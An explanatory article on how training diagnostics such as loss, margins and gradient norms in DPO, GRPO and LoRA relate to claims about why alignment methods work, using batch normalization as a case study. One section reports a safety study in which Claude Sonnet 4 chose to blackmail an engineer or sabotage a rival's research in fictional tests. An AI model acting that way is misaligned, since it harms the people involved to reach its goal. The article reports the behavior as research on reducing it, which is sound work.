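# What training-dynamics diagnostics can and cannot show about why an alignment method works

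## Alignment training and the quantities it logs

Alignment training aims to make a language model helpful and safe. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. During alignment training, the program logs figures such as the size of the error and how often the model ranks a good response above a bad one. Papers that propose a new method often use these figures to explain why it works. A *diagnostic* is any such quantity, measured during or after training to describe how the training went. A *mechanistic claim* is a claim that a method produces its benefit by changing some particular thing. A diagnostic can be weak evidence for a mechanistic claim because it usually depends on more than the method. The optimizer, the number format and the length of the responses can all change it.

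### Probabilities, loss and gradients

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product becomes tiny for long responses, so programs work with its logarithm. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6. Because each extra token multiplies in another probability, longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, whatever their quality.

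The model's weights are the adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that determine these probabilities. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on some examples by a chosen standard. The gradient is a vector that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.

In each training step, the program draws a batch, a small set of examples, and computes the model's probabilities and the loss on it. It then works backward through the network to find the gradient, and an optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight against its gradient entry, in proportion to that entry. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, and its common variant AdamW also shrinks the weights a little at each step. Because a batch is only a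 sample of the data, its gradient is an estimate of the gradient over all the data and varies from batch to batch.

### Three ways of training

*WildTrace* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning as the standard components of current post-training. Developers often use them in sequence. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) trained two base models with supervised fine-tuning on 4.4 million examples, then five stages of reinforcement learning on about 169,000 prompts, and finally a preference stage on roughly a thousand pairs of responses. The preference stage made one pass over the data in batches of 32 pairs, or about thirty updates. Safety fine-tuning uses the same methods on data about harmful requests.

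Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good responses and raises the probability of those responses. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the log-probability of the target response, usually averaged over tokens. The loss has no term for bad responses. When averaged over tokens, a loss of 1.83 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.16 per token, and a loss of 1.52 to about 0.22.

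Direct preference optimization, or DPO, brings the bad responses in. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, which people or another model have ranked. Developers had usually trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then run reinforcement learning against it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory for that older procedure and two for DPO. The DPO loss for one example is

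L = −log σ(β·m)

where the margin m is

m = [log p(y⁺|x) − log q(y⁺|x)] − [log p(y⁻|x) − log q(y⁻|x)]

p is the probability under the model being trained, and q is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of DPO. In log-probability, the margin is how much more the model being trained favors the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model does. The coefficient β (beta), often 0.1, multiplies the margin. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

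At the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, whatever the data. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected response −42, and training moves them to −38 and −45. The margin is then 2 − (−3) = 5, and with beta at 0.1 the loss is 0.474. If training had moved them to −41 and −48 instead, the margin and the loss would be the same, but the preferred response would have become less likely than at the start.

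*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula from a familiar reinforcement learning objective, which is to maximize expected reward minus β times the model's KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) over responses sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The best model under this objective multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for r gives β·log(p/q) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired choices, then sets the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to the sigmoid of the difference in reward. The prompt term cancels in that difference, leaving σ(β·m). This is why training software labels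 β·log(p/q) the "implicit reward" of a response, even though DPO trains no separate reward model.

Differentiating the loss gives the gradient:

−β·σ(−β·m)·[∇log p(y⁺|x) − ∇log p(y⁻|x)]

The symbol ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. A step against this gradient pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor in front starts at size β/2 and shrinks toward zero as the margin grows.

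DPO is somewhat less well regarded than it was in 2024. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among the models that use it, but he thinks most labs can reach higher peak performance with other methods.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores given to its own responses. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each with a reward model or an automatic check. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The update raises the probability of the tokens in responses with positive advantage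 and lowers it for those with negative advantage. If all four answers are right, the prompt contributes nothing to the update because no score differs from the average.

The original GRPO method also restrains changes to the model in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it is a set distance from its value under the model that generated the response. A second term penalizes KL divergence from the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and a penalty coefficient of 0.04. PPO, the predecessor of GRPO, trains a second network to predict scores and uses its predictions as the baseline, whereas GRPO computes the baseline from the group of responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO because it calculates a response's advantage solely by comparing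 it with other responses to the same prompt.

*DeepSeekMath* also writes the gradients of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO in the same form, as a sum of token log-probability gradients, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, but depends on how responses compare in DPO and GRPO. In this form, the methods differ in where the responses come from and how heavily each one is weighted.

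### What a run logs, and what comes afterwards

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* and *GRPO Trainer*, two documentation pages for the open-source training library TRL, define most of the quantities that papers report. The last two rows of the table cover measurements that researchers make on the finished model.

| Quantity | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Loss | Average the method's loss over the examples since the last log entry |
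| Gradient norm | Square every entry of the batch gradient, add the squares, take the square root |
| Margin | Average m, or β·m, over the preference pairs |
| Ranking accuracy | Count the share of pairs with a margin above zero |
| KL divergence | Estimate it from token probabilities on responses that the model has just sampled |
| Reward | Average the scores of the sampled responses |
| Changed weights | Compare the weights before and after training one by one, and count those that differ by a stated test |
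| Probe accuracy | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activations, then score it on held-out examples |

The same name can refer to different quantities in different methods. In GRPO, the loss hardly measures error. Advantages within a group sum to zero by construction, so the terms of the original loss cancel at the first update after sampling, and the logged value is zero apart from any KL penalty. The gradient does not cancel, because each advantage multiplies the gradient of a different response. A forum post titled *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* reports this pattern of zero loss with a nonzero reward and gradient norm, which looks like a fault but isn't necessarily one.

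Even where the loss measures error, a model with a lower loss can be worse. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, continued pre-training a 30-billion-parameter model on Cantonese and Hong Kong text at several learning rates, which set the size of each update. One high rate brought the training loss down to 1.52, but the model's benchmark average, 67.65, was no better than the 67.69 it had before. A rate less than a third as high left the loss higher, at 1.66, but raised the average to 68.47. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) follows the common practice of keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held out from training). This guards against memorization but still relies on the loss tracking what the developer cares about.

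The gradient norm is the length of a vector with billions of entries and doesn't record the vector's direction. TRL logs the norm before gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set length, so the logged value can be much larger than the norm of the gradient that reaches the optimizer. In DPO, the norm also scales with beta. At the first step, halving beta halves the norm for the same model and data.

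Margins need a check on their units. TRL's logged margin includes the factor beta, so it is β·m. A sample log in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* shows, at step 50, average rewards of 0.0536 for preferred and 0.0322 for rejected responses, a margin of 0.0021 and a loss of 0.684. The guide defines the margin as the difference between the two rewards, but that difference is about 0.021, ten times the printed figure, and the guide's example command sets beta to 0.1. The rewards must already include beta, and the printed margin must include it twice, because the average loss could not fall below 0.692 if β·m averaged only 0.0021. An average of 0.021 allows a loss as low as about 0.682. In plain log-probability, the margin at that step is about 0.21, so a reader comparing it with a margin that includes beta twice could be off by a factor of a hundred without noticing.

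Ranking accuracy does not have this problem, because multiplying by beta cannot change a sign. But it is measured relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −30, and training changes only the preferred response's, to −39, the pair counts as correctly ranked even though the trained model is still thousands of times more likely to produce the rejected response.

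Hugging Face's TRL library logs the KL divergence in GRPO runs only when the penalty coefficient is nonzero. Hugging Face sets the coefficient to zero by default, citing studies that found the penalty unnecessary. Under that default, a paper that explains a GRPO result by how little the model drifted from its starting point has to measure the drift separately.

Measurements on the finished model involve choices too. The number of weights counted as changed depends on whether values must match exactly or only within a tolerance to be treated as equal. To use a probe, researchers must choose which property to look for and where in the model to look. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate logistic regression to the output of each attention head (a component that combines information from different positions in the text) at the last token. High accuracy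 shows that a simple classifier can recover the property from that head's output, but not that the model uses it there.

### From a number to an explanation

In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues already use the formula for its gradient to offer "a mechanistic understanding" of the method. They interpret the factor σ(−β·m) as a weight that concentrates training on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. They support this interpretation with an intervention, an experiment that deliberately changes the supposed cause. When they removed the weight, the model's summaries collapsed into a single word repeated over and over.

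However, the experiment does not isolate the proposed explanation. The reference model enters the DPO gradient only through this weight, so removing the weight also removes the reference model and the mechanism that stops training from pushing a pair apart indefinitely. The collapse shows that something in the weight matters, but not which part. In their appendix, Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of any limit on how far the likelihood of rejected responses can fall.

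Later papers often show that a new method outperforms an old one, then attribute the improvement to one quantity the new method changes. In *AdaDPO*, for example, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) alter the DPO loss to equalize two gradient sizes, report better scores than DPO's on one benchmark, and credit the balanced gradients. But a new loss rarely changes only one quantity, and until someone tests the changes separately, the better score can only be attributed to all of them together.

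Hu and colleagues find that probes distinguish safe from unsafe answers almost perfectly in every layer. They take this, together with a test that disables some attention heads, as evidence that current safety training is shallow, then design their method to supply the missing reasoning. Good benchmark results for such a method may not confirm the diagnosis, since extra training on carefully built safety data could help even if the diagnosis were wrong.

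Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, use the probability of preferred responses, recorded over the course of training, to explain why their safety-training method works. One term of their loss separates preferred from rejected responses, and the other pulls the probabilities of both toward the reference model's. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2, the probability of preferred responses dropped sharply under DPO and under SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, but their own method largely prevented the drop. They conclude that their method avoids two common side effects, refusal of harmless requests and loss of quality, because it stays near the reference model.

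That curve comes from one model, whereas their main benchmark results pool eight model families. Their loss also differs from DPO's in both terms, so the comparison cannot show whether the pull toward the reference model causes the benefit. A further experiment on Llama-3.1 tests this more directly, because it varies the strength of that pull and keeps the other term fixed. Cherednichenko and Klypa report that their method beat DPO and SafeDPO on helpfulness and on refusals of harmless requests at every strength they tried. The advantage remained even at the weakest pull, which suggests that the other term contributes too.

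## What counts as evidence for a mechanism

Suppose a new preference-training method halves the gradient norm and raises a benchmark score by six points. Its developers could make four claims about the norm, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. Description: the norm was half as large in this run.
2. Prediction: runs with smaller norms tend to score higher.
3. Causation: reducing the norm raises the score.
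4. Mediation: the method raises the score by reducing the norm.

A mechanistic claim is a claim of mediation.

### Evidence for each claim

A description needs a clear definition and a correct measurement. Even that can go wrong, as with the logged margin that includes beta twice.

A prediction also needs to be tested on runs that weren't used to find the pattern. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes with DPO over a dense grid of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and beta). The settings with the lowest validation loss corresponded only weakly to those with the best benchmark results.

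A good predictor need not be a cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. The philosopher James Woodward bases his account of causation on this difference. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for such an intervention. It must fix the value of X by itself, overriding X's usual causes. It must not affect Y except through X. It must not be caused by anything that influences Y by another route. It must also leave Y's other causes unchanged. If patients given a drug recover because they expect to, giving the drug fails the second condition, because it affects recovery through their expectations rather than through the drug.

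Changing one setting in a training run often affects more than one thing that could influence the result. For example, halving beta in DPO halves the gradient norm at the first step, but it also makes the gradient fade more slowly as the margin grows. If the score improves, either change could be responsible, so the improvement doesn't show that a smaller norm helps.

Mediation requires splitting the method's effect by route. In the simplest case, the effects add up to a + bc, where b is the change the method makes to the norm, c is the change in score per unit of norm, and a is the method's effect by all other routes. Suppose the method lowers the norm from 2 to 1, each unit of reduction adds one point to the score, and the total gain is six points. Then b and c are both −1, so bc is 1 and a is 5. Lowering the norm does raise the score, but five-sixths of the gain comes by other routes.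 An experimenter could find this out by using the method while holding the norm at 2, which would leave a gain of five points.

Intervening on a cause does not always change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that X can affect Y along two routes that cancel, so that an intervention on X leaves Y unchanged. Causes can also have backups. If a second gene switches on when a geneticist silences the first, the trait persists and the first gene looks irrelevant. The geneticist can reveal the first gene's effect by keeping the second inactive while varying the first. Similarly, if two features of a loss both keep a model close to its starting point, removing either one may change little, while removing both could be disastrous.

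The size of an effect also depends on background conditions. An experiment on one model with one optimizer establishes a mechanism only for that combination, and further experiments are needed to show how far the mechanism extends.

### The case of batch normalization

Batch normalization makes neural network training faster and more stable. For each unit in a layer, it takes the unit's values across the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then usually applies a learned scale and offset. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced the technique in 2015, attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as training updates the layers before it. Later layers have to keep adjusting to this change, and normalization should reduce it. Researchers widely accepted this explanation.

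In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization works by reducing shifts in layer inputs. They trained three versions of an image classifier on a standard set of small pictures: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after it. The mean and variance of the noise changed at every training step, so the next layer's inputs kept shifting. The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than the one without it, although its layer inputs were the least stable of the three. When they added the same amount of noise to the network without batch normalization, it failed to train at all.

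This experiment tests mediation directly, because it keeps the method and removes the route through which the method supposedly works. The network without batch normalization shows how large the original benefit was, so "almost as well" means that nearly all of that benefit survived. The noise could in principle help training by some other route and so hide the harm from the shift, but that seems unlikely given what it did to the unnormalized network. The result leaves open that batch normalization makes a network more tolerant of shift, which is a different claim from saying that it reduces shift.

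The mean and variance of the inputs may be the wrong measure of shift, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried one closer to what the optimizer works with. They compared a layer's gradient before the preceding layers update, G, with its gradient afterward, G′, and measured shift as the length of G − G′. By this measure, networks with batch normalization had about as much shift as those without, and sometimes more. In a 25-layer linear network, the unnormalized version had almost no shift. With batch normalization, G and G′ were almost uncorrelated, yet the network reached a far better loss.

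"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" argues that batch normalization helps by smoothing the loss landscape. The loss and its gradient then change less abruptly as the weights move, so the optimizer can safely take larger steps. Early in training, the gradient's variation along its own direction differed by nearly two orders of magnitude between networks with and without batch normalization. The paper also proves bounds on the gradient for a single normalized layer. Other ways of normalizing, such as dividing by the average absolute value, smoothed the landscape and improved training about as much as batch normalization did, even though they increased the shift in layer inputs.

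The evidence that batch normalization works by smoothing the loss landscape is weaker than the evidence against the covariate shift explanation. Smoothness accompanied better training, but no experiment made the landscape rough again while keeping batch normalization. The experiments with alternative normalizations come close to testing smoothness without batch normalization, but those methods also center and rescale activations, which might help for reasons other than smoothness.

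Batch normalization also doesn't smooth the loss in every network. In *PyHessian* (2019), Yao, Gholami and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss from its second derivatives. Removing batch normalization led to sharper minima in image networks of 32 and 38 layers but to a flatter landscape in a 20-layer one. They add that Santurkar and colleagues' 2018 theory covers one layer at a time and doesn't extend to a whole network. However, they studied residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers. Santurkar and colleagues left these out on purpose because the shortcuts seem to bring some of the same benefits as batch normalization. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) instead attributes the benefit to training the length and direction of the weights separately.

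The case also illustrates a complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) that some papers present speculation as explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure the change in distribution, so their claim was too vague to be clearly true or false, yet later papers repeated it as well known. Lipton and Steinhardt cite two of Steinhardt's own papers as further examples. They accept speculation that is labeled as such, and they praise the paper that introduced dropout, another training technique, for confining its comparison with sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) agrees that covariate shift does not seem to be a valid explanation, but considers it no worse than "thousands of similarly vague claims" published every year.

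### Six tests

The noise experiment is an example of the first test below. Each test addresses a different rival explanation.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the supposed cause and keep the method | Hold the quantity at its old value, or disrupt it, while using the method | The benefit comes by another route |
| Produce the supposed cause without the method | Change the quantity by other means in the baseline | The quantity is a by-product |
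| Swap the optimizer | Run the same loss and data under, for example, SGD and AdamW | The quantity reflects the optimizer |
| Match step sizes | Adjust learning rates until both methods move the weights equally far per step | The method only takes larger or smaller steps |
| Tune the baseline equally | Give both methods the same search over learning rate, beta and other settings | The baseline had poor settings |
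| Repeat over seeds | Train again with different random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the data | The difference is luck |

The first test removes the supposed cause. If the benefit disappears too, the cause may be necessary, or the removal may have broken something else. For example, when Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting factor from DPO's gradient, they also removed the reference model. The second test introduces the supposed cause without the method. If this produces the benefit, the cause is sufficient in that setting, though the method itself may still work differently. Activation patching applies both tests inside a trained model by replacing chosen activations with those from another model or run.

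Running all six tests is impractical for most papers. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that ablation, which means removing parts of a method to see what each contributes, is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the method. Robustness checks and a close look at a model's errors can also help.

### What equal tuning removes

A method's benefit can disappear when the methods being compared are tuned equally, which leaves nothing for a mechanism to explain. Lipton and Steinhardt describe an early case in which Melis and colleagues found that a series of improvements in language modeling came from better tuning, not from the new architectures. Under equal conditions, a network design that had hardly changed since 1997 did best.

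The same thing has happened with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of fine-tuning language models with fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds to each chosen weight matrix the product of two much smaller matrices, which it trains. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on proposed improvements to LoRA and found that 46 presented results at one fixed learning rate. It also compared plain LoRA with nine variants over a wide range of learning rates, on models of up to 13 billion parameters. The methods did best at different rates, but their best results were within 1–2% of each other. When the smallest model was trained on mathematics, the best and worst of the ten methods were 0.84 percentage points apart, averaged over three training runs. Yet the best learning rates for plain LoRA and a variant called PiSSA differed by a factor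 of ten, so a comparison at a single rate could have favored either one.

A diagnostic can make a gain look like evidence for a method's mechanism even when tuning the baseline's learning rate would also produce that gain. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the variant LoRA-GA begins training with gradients about 100 times larger than plain LoRA's. At a learning rate of one millionth, LoRA-GA scored 64.06 on a set of grade-school math problems, against 52.82 for plain LoRA. The larger gradients help at that rate because plain LoRA's updates are too small, but a higher learning rate also fixes that. With each method at its best rate, plain LoRA outperformed most of the variants.

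Some gains remain when the baseline uses its best learning rate. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a variant of LoRA that adapts the learning rate separately for different components of the added matrices. Across six overall learning rates on a 7-billion-parameter model, the variant's lead over plain LoRA ranged from 3.3 to 13.7 points. The lead was smallest at plain LoRA's best rate, where plain LoRA scored 77.6%. That 3.3-point lead is the fairest estimate of the new method's contribution, and most of the 13.7-point lead reflects a poor choice of rate for the baseline.

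Equal tuning has also narrowed the differences among preference-training methods. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods, including DPO, and tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each. Two of the methods, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no beta. Adding and tuning one raised ASFT's win rate on a summarization task by 43.4 points, more than most papers claim for a new method. They conclude that, after tuning, the other methods do about as well as DPO or worse.

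A difference between pairwise and pointwise methods remained on an 8-billion-parameter model. The four pairwise methods, including DPO, train on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The four pointwise methods push each response's score up or down separately. On one benchmark of difficult user requests, the pairwise methods had win rates of 19.0–21.5% and the pointwise ones 13.5–17.3%. ORPO and ASFT are the most informative pair because they score responses with the same formula and differ mainly in whether they compare the two scores. ORPO reached 20.9% and ASFT 13.5%, which is fairly good evidence that the comparison matters but doesn't show why.

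### Seeds, and why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

Scores on small benchmarks are very noisy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested published models on mathematics problems. AIME 2024, one of the tests, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Across the tests examined, a model's score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Several of the models had been trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and most of these showed no meaningful improvement over it when scores were averaged over repeated evaluations. DeepScaleR was the exception, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 against the starting model's 28.7%.

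These results don't establish how well reinforcement learning works in general. The models were small and date from early 2025, and reinforcement learning did produce significant gains when it started from models without earlier training in reasoning. The study's seeds also varied only the answers sampled from finished models. A claim about a training method also needs repeated training runs, which add their own variation.

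A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equal. Open-RS1, one of the retested models, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 6.0 over ten seeds, and its starting model scored 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8. The standard error of the difference is √(6.0²/10 + 4.8²/10), or about 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +5. This interval excludes a gain of ten points, the low end of what the Open-RS developers had reported, but it includes a real gain or loss of three points.

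To show that two methods are equal for practical purposes, an experimenter has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of one point and this much variation, the experimenter would need more than 200 seeds per model.

Overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two methods perform equally. Scores of 10 ± 2 and 13 ± 2 overlap, yet the interval for their difference is about 3 ± 2.8, which excludes zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues treat overlapping intervals on a 3-billion-parameter model as a sign that the methods are statistically similar, but the overlap does not show this. Their argument for the 8-billion-parameter model is better. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so if the grouping made no difference, the actual division would have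 a 1 in 70 chance of producing the largest gap. This is the p-value of 0.014 that they report.

In a test of mechanism, if removing a supposed cause makes no significant difference over three runs, the cause may still account for a good part of the benefit. The batch normalization experiment avoided this problem because the benefit was large and nearly all of it remained without the supposed cause.

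### Varying the data in safety training

In safety training, the supposed cause is often a property of the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied one such case at Anthropic, Claude's developer, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested models in fictional situations that offered an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging a rival's research. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of cases.

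Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. A second dataset contained new responses generated with an extra instruction to think about ethics and rules, which was removed before training. The assistant took the right action in both datasets but discussed its values more often in the second. Training on the second brought the rate down to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

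In another dataset, users faced the dilemma and the assistant advised them. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues also removed steps from the process that produced the advice. The rate was 2%, within the error bars of the full process, when they removed the step that revised the users' prompts. It was 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

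On a broader automated assessment of behavior outside the training cases, the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on situations close to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior on these separate measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such situations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. After that training, the blackmail rate still accurately described Sonnet 4.5's behavior on the test but no longer predicted its behavior elsewhere.

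These experiments are strong evidence that the way the answers are written affects behavior, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, that the data works by teaching the model ethical reasoning. Rewriting an answer can also change its tone, length and level of detail, so a sharper test would vary the reasoning while holding those fixed. Kutasov and colleagues call the mechanism a hypothesis and say they lack complete explanations for several of their findings.

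### When a diagnostic is enough

It would be unreasonable to demand all of this for every gradient-norm plot. Comparing two methods at six learning rates with three seeds each takes 36 training runs, whereas the norm is already in the log. Diagnostics are also useful for finding faults. For example, a DPO loss that stays at 0.693 suggests that training is not changing the model. Diagnostics can also save computing time. Mahadik found that checkpoints from partway through training provide a signal for choosing hyperparameters. Even a wrong explanation can lead to a useful method. Ioffe and Szegedy developed batch normalization to reduce covariate shift, and the technique worked.

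Description or prediction is enough for a developer to stop a broken run, choose a checkpoint or decide what to test next, provided that any predictor has proved reliable in a similar setting. The mechanism matters when someone wants to simplify the method, apply it to a different model or optimizer, or argue that the resulting model is safe. For example, a developer who trusted the covariate-shift explanation of batch normalization would have ruled out alternative normalizations that work about as well but increase the shift.

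## Gradient size depends on the variable chosen

A derivative gives the change in one quantity per unit change in another, so its size depends on how the second quantity is expressed. In supervised fine-tuning, for example, the loss on a response with probability P is −log P. The derivative of this loss with respect to P is −1/P, which is −100 when P is 0.01 and −2 when P is 0.5, a fiftyfold difference. The derivative with respect to log P is −1 in both cases.

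Changing units, such as from miles to kilometers, multiplies every derivative by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. Differentiating with respect to log P instead of P multiplies each derivative by P, which differs between responses, so it can change which of two gradients is larger.

Training software logs gradients with respect to the weights, but the same model can also be written with different weights. If a developer multiplies one of LoRA's two small matrices by ten and divides the other by ten, the model's outputs stay the same, but the first matrix's gradient becomes ten times smaller and the second's ten times larger.

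### The argument that DPO favors suppression

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, wanted to explain two complaints about DPO: that models learn to avoid bad responses without learning to produce good ones, and that DPO works poorly after weak supervised fine-tuning. They treat the loss as a function of two numbers, each response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. Let P_w and P_l be the trained model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, and R_w and R_l the reference model's. The derivative for the preferred response, divided by the derivative for the rejected one, has size

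(P_l/R_l) / (P_w/R_w)

Training tends to raise P_w and lower P_l, so this ratio falls below 1. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones. They leave experiments to future work.

Chen and colleagues base AdaDPO on this argument and also state it in plain probabilities, where the ratio is P_l/P_w. In their example, P_w is 0.10 and P_l is 0.02, so the derivative for the preferred response is one-fifth of the derivative for the rejected one. They infer that DPO's training signal is five times stronger on the rejected response.

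Feng and colleagues' ratio equals e^(−m), where m is the margin, so it is 1 at the first step and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. A growing imbalance of this kind therefore adds no information to the margin curve. The ratio in plain probabilities need not start at 1. If P_w is 0.10 and P_l is 0.02 at the first step, it is 1/5, and it would be 5 if the two probabilities were swapped.

Other papers repeat the argument. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) show in *3D-Properties* that the derivative with respect to P_l goes to infinity as P_l approaches zero. The derivative with respect to log P_l goes to zero. They also say that a separate reward model avoids the problem because its gradients are balanced, but they take those gradients with respect to the reward. DPO's gradients are also balanced with respect to its corresponding quantity, the implicit reward β·log(p/q).

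*InfoPO* (2025) infers that a tiny P_l causes a very large weight update, because it writes the rejected response's part of the gradient as ∇P_l/P_l, which has a small denominator. But ∇P_l equals P_l·∇log P_l, so the numerator shrinks as well.

### One pair of responses in three variables

A softmax turns a model's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose a model uses a single softmax to choose among many complete responses, each with its own logit. For Chen and colleagues' example, the derivatives then have the following sizes, where c is β·σ(−β·m), the factor that both responses share.

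| Variable | Preferred (P_w = 0.10) | Rejected (P_l = 0.02) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10c | 50c | 1/5 |
| Log-probability | c | c | 1 |
| Logit | c | c | 1 |

The derivatives have opposite signs, and those for all other logits are zero. Gradient descent on the logits therefore raises the preferred logit by some small amount d and lowers the rejected one by d. To first order, the probabilities change by

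- P_w: 0.10 × (1 − 0.10 + 0.02) × d ≈ +0.092d
- P_l: −0.02 × (1 − 0.02 + 0.10) × d ≈ −0.022d

The preferred probability moves about four times as far as the rejected one, although the ratio of 1/5 seemed to imply the opposite. The preferred probability moves farther whenever the preferred response is the more likely of the two and other responses have some probability, because the rise in P_w exceeds the fall in P_l by (P_w − P_l)(1 − P_w − P_l)d.

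A large derivative of the loss with respect to P_l means that a given change in P_l would alter the loss a lot. It doesn't mean that training will change P_l quickly. In a softmax, a small probability changes little for a given change in its logit, and this cancels the large derivative.

Which response moves faster also depends on the variable. In the example, log P_w rises by 0.92d and log P_l falls by 1.08d, so the rejected response moves slightly further in relative terms, but much less than five times as far.

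Some theoretical work on DPO contains the same result. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives equal and opposite logit steps for DPO, but attributes DPO's weaknesses to imbalance in probability space. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) analyzes a softmax with only two responses and finds that the rate at which DPO lowers the rejected response's probability contains that probability as a factor, so the decline slows as the response becomes rare.

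AdaDPO corrects the supposed imbalance by multiplying the preferred response's coefficient by P_w/P_l, which is 5 here. This makes the derivatives with respect to probability equal, but the probabilities themselves then move less equally. If the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other responses, P_w moves about fourteen times as far as P_l, compared with four times as far without the correction.

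Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's gradients are balanced with respect to log-probabilities. They defend using probabilities by arguing that the imbalance there reflects how fast P_w and P_l change during training. They add that AdaDPO deliberately unbalances the log-probability gradients to keep raising the preferred response's probability once the model is confident. A model produces responses in proportion to their probabilities, so a developer may care more about P_w than about its logarithm. DPO's shared factor c also shrinks as the margin grows, and extra weight on the preferred response partly offsets this. These are reasonable grounds to favor preferred responses, but they don't show that DPO suppresses rejected ones faster.

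### Responses made of many tokens

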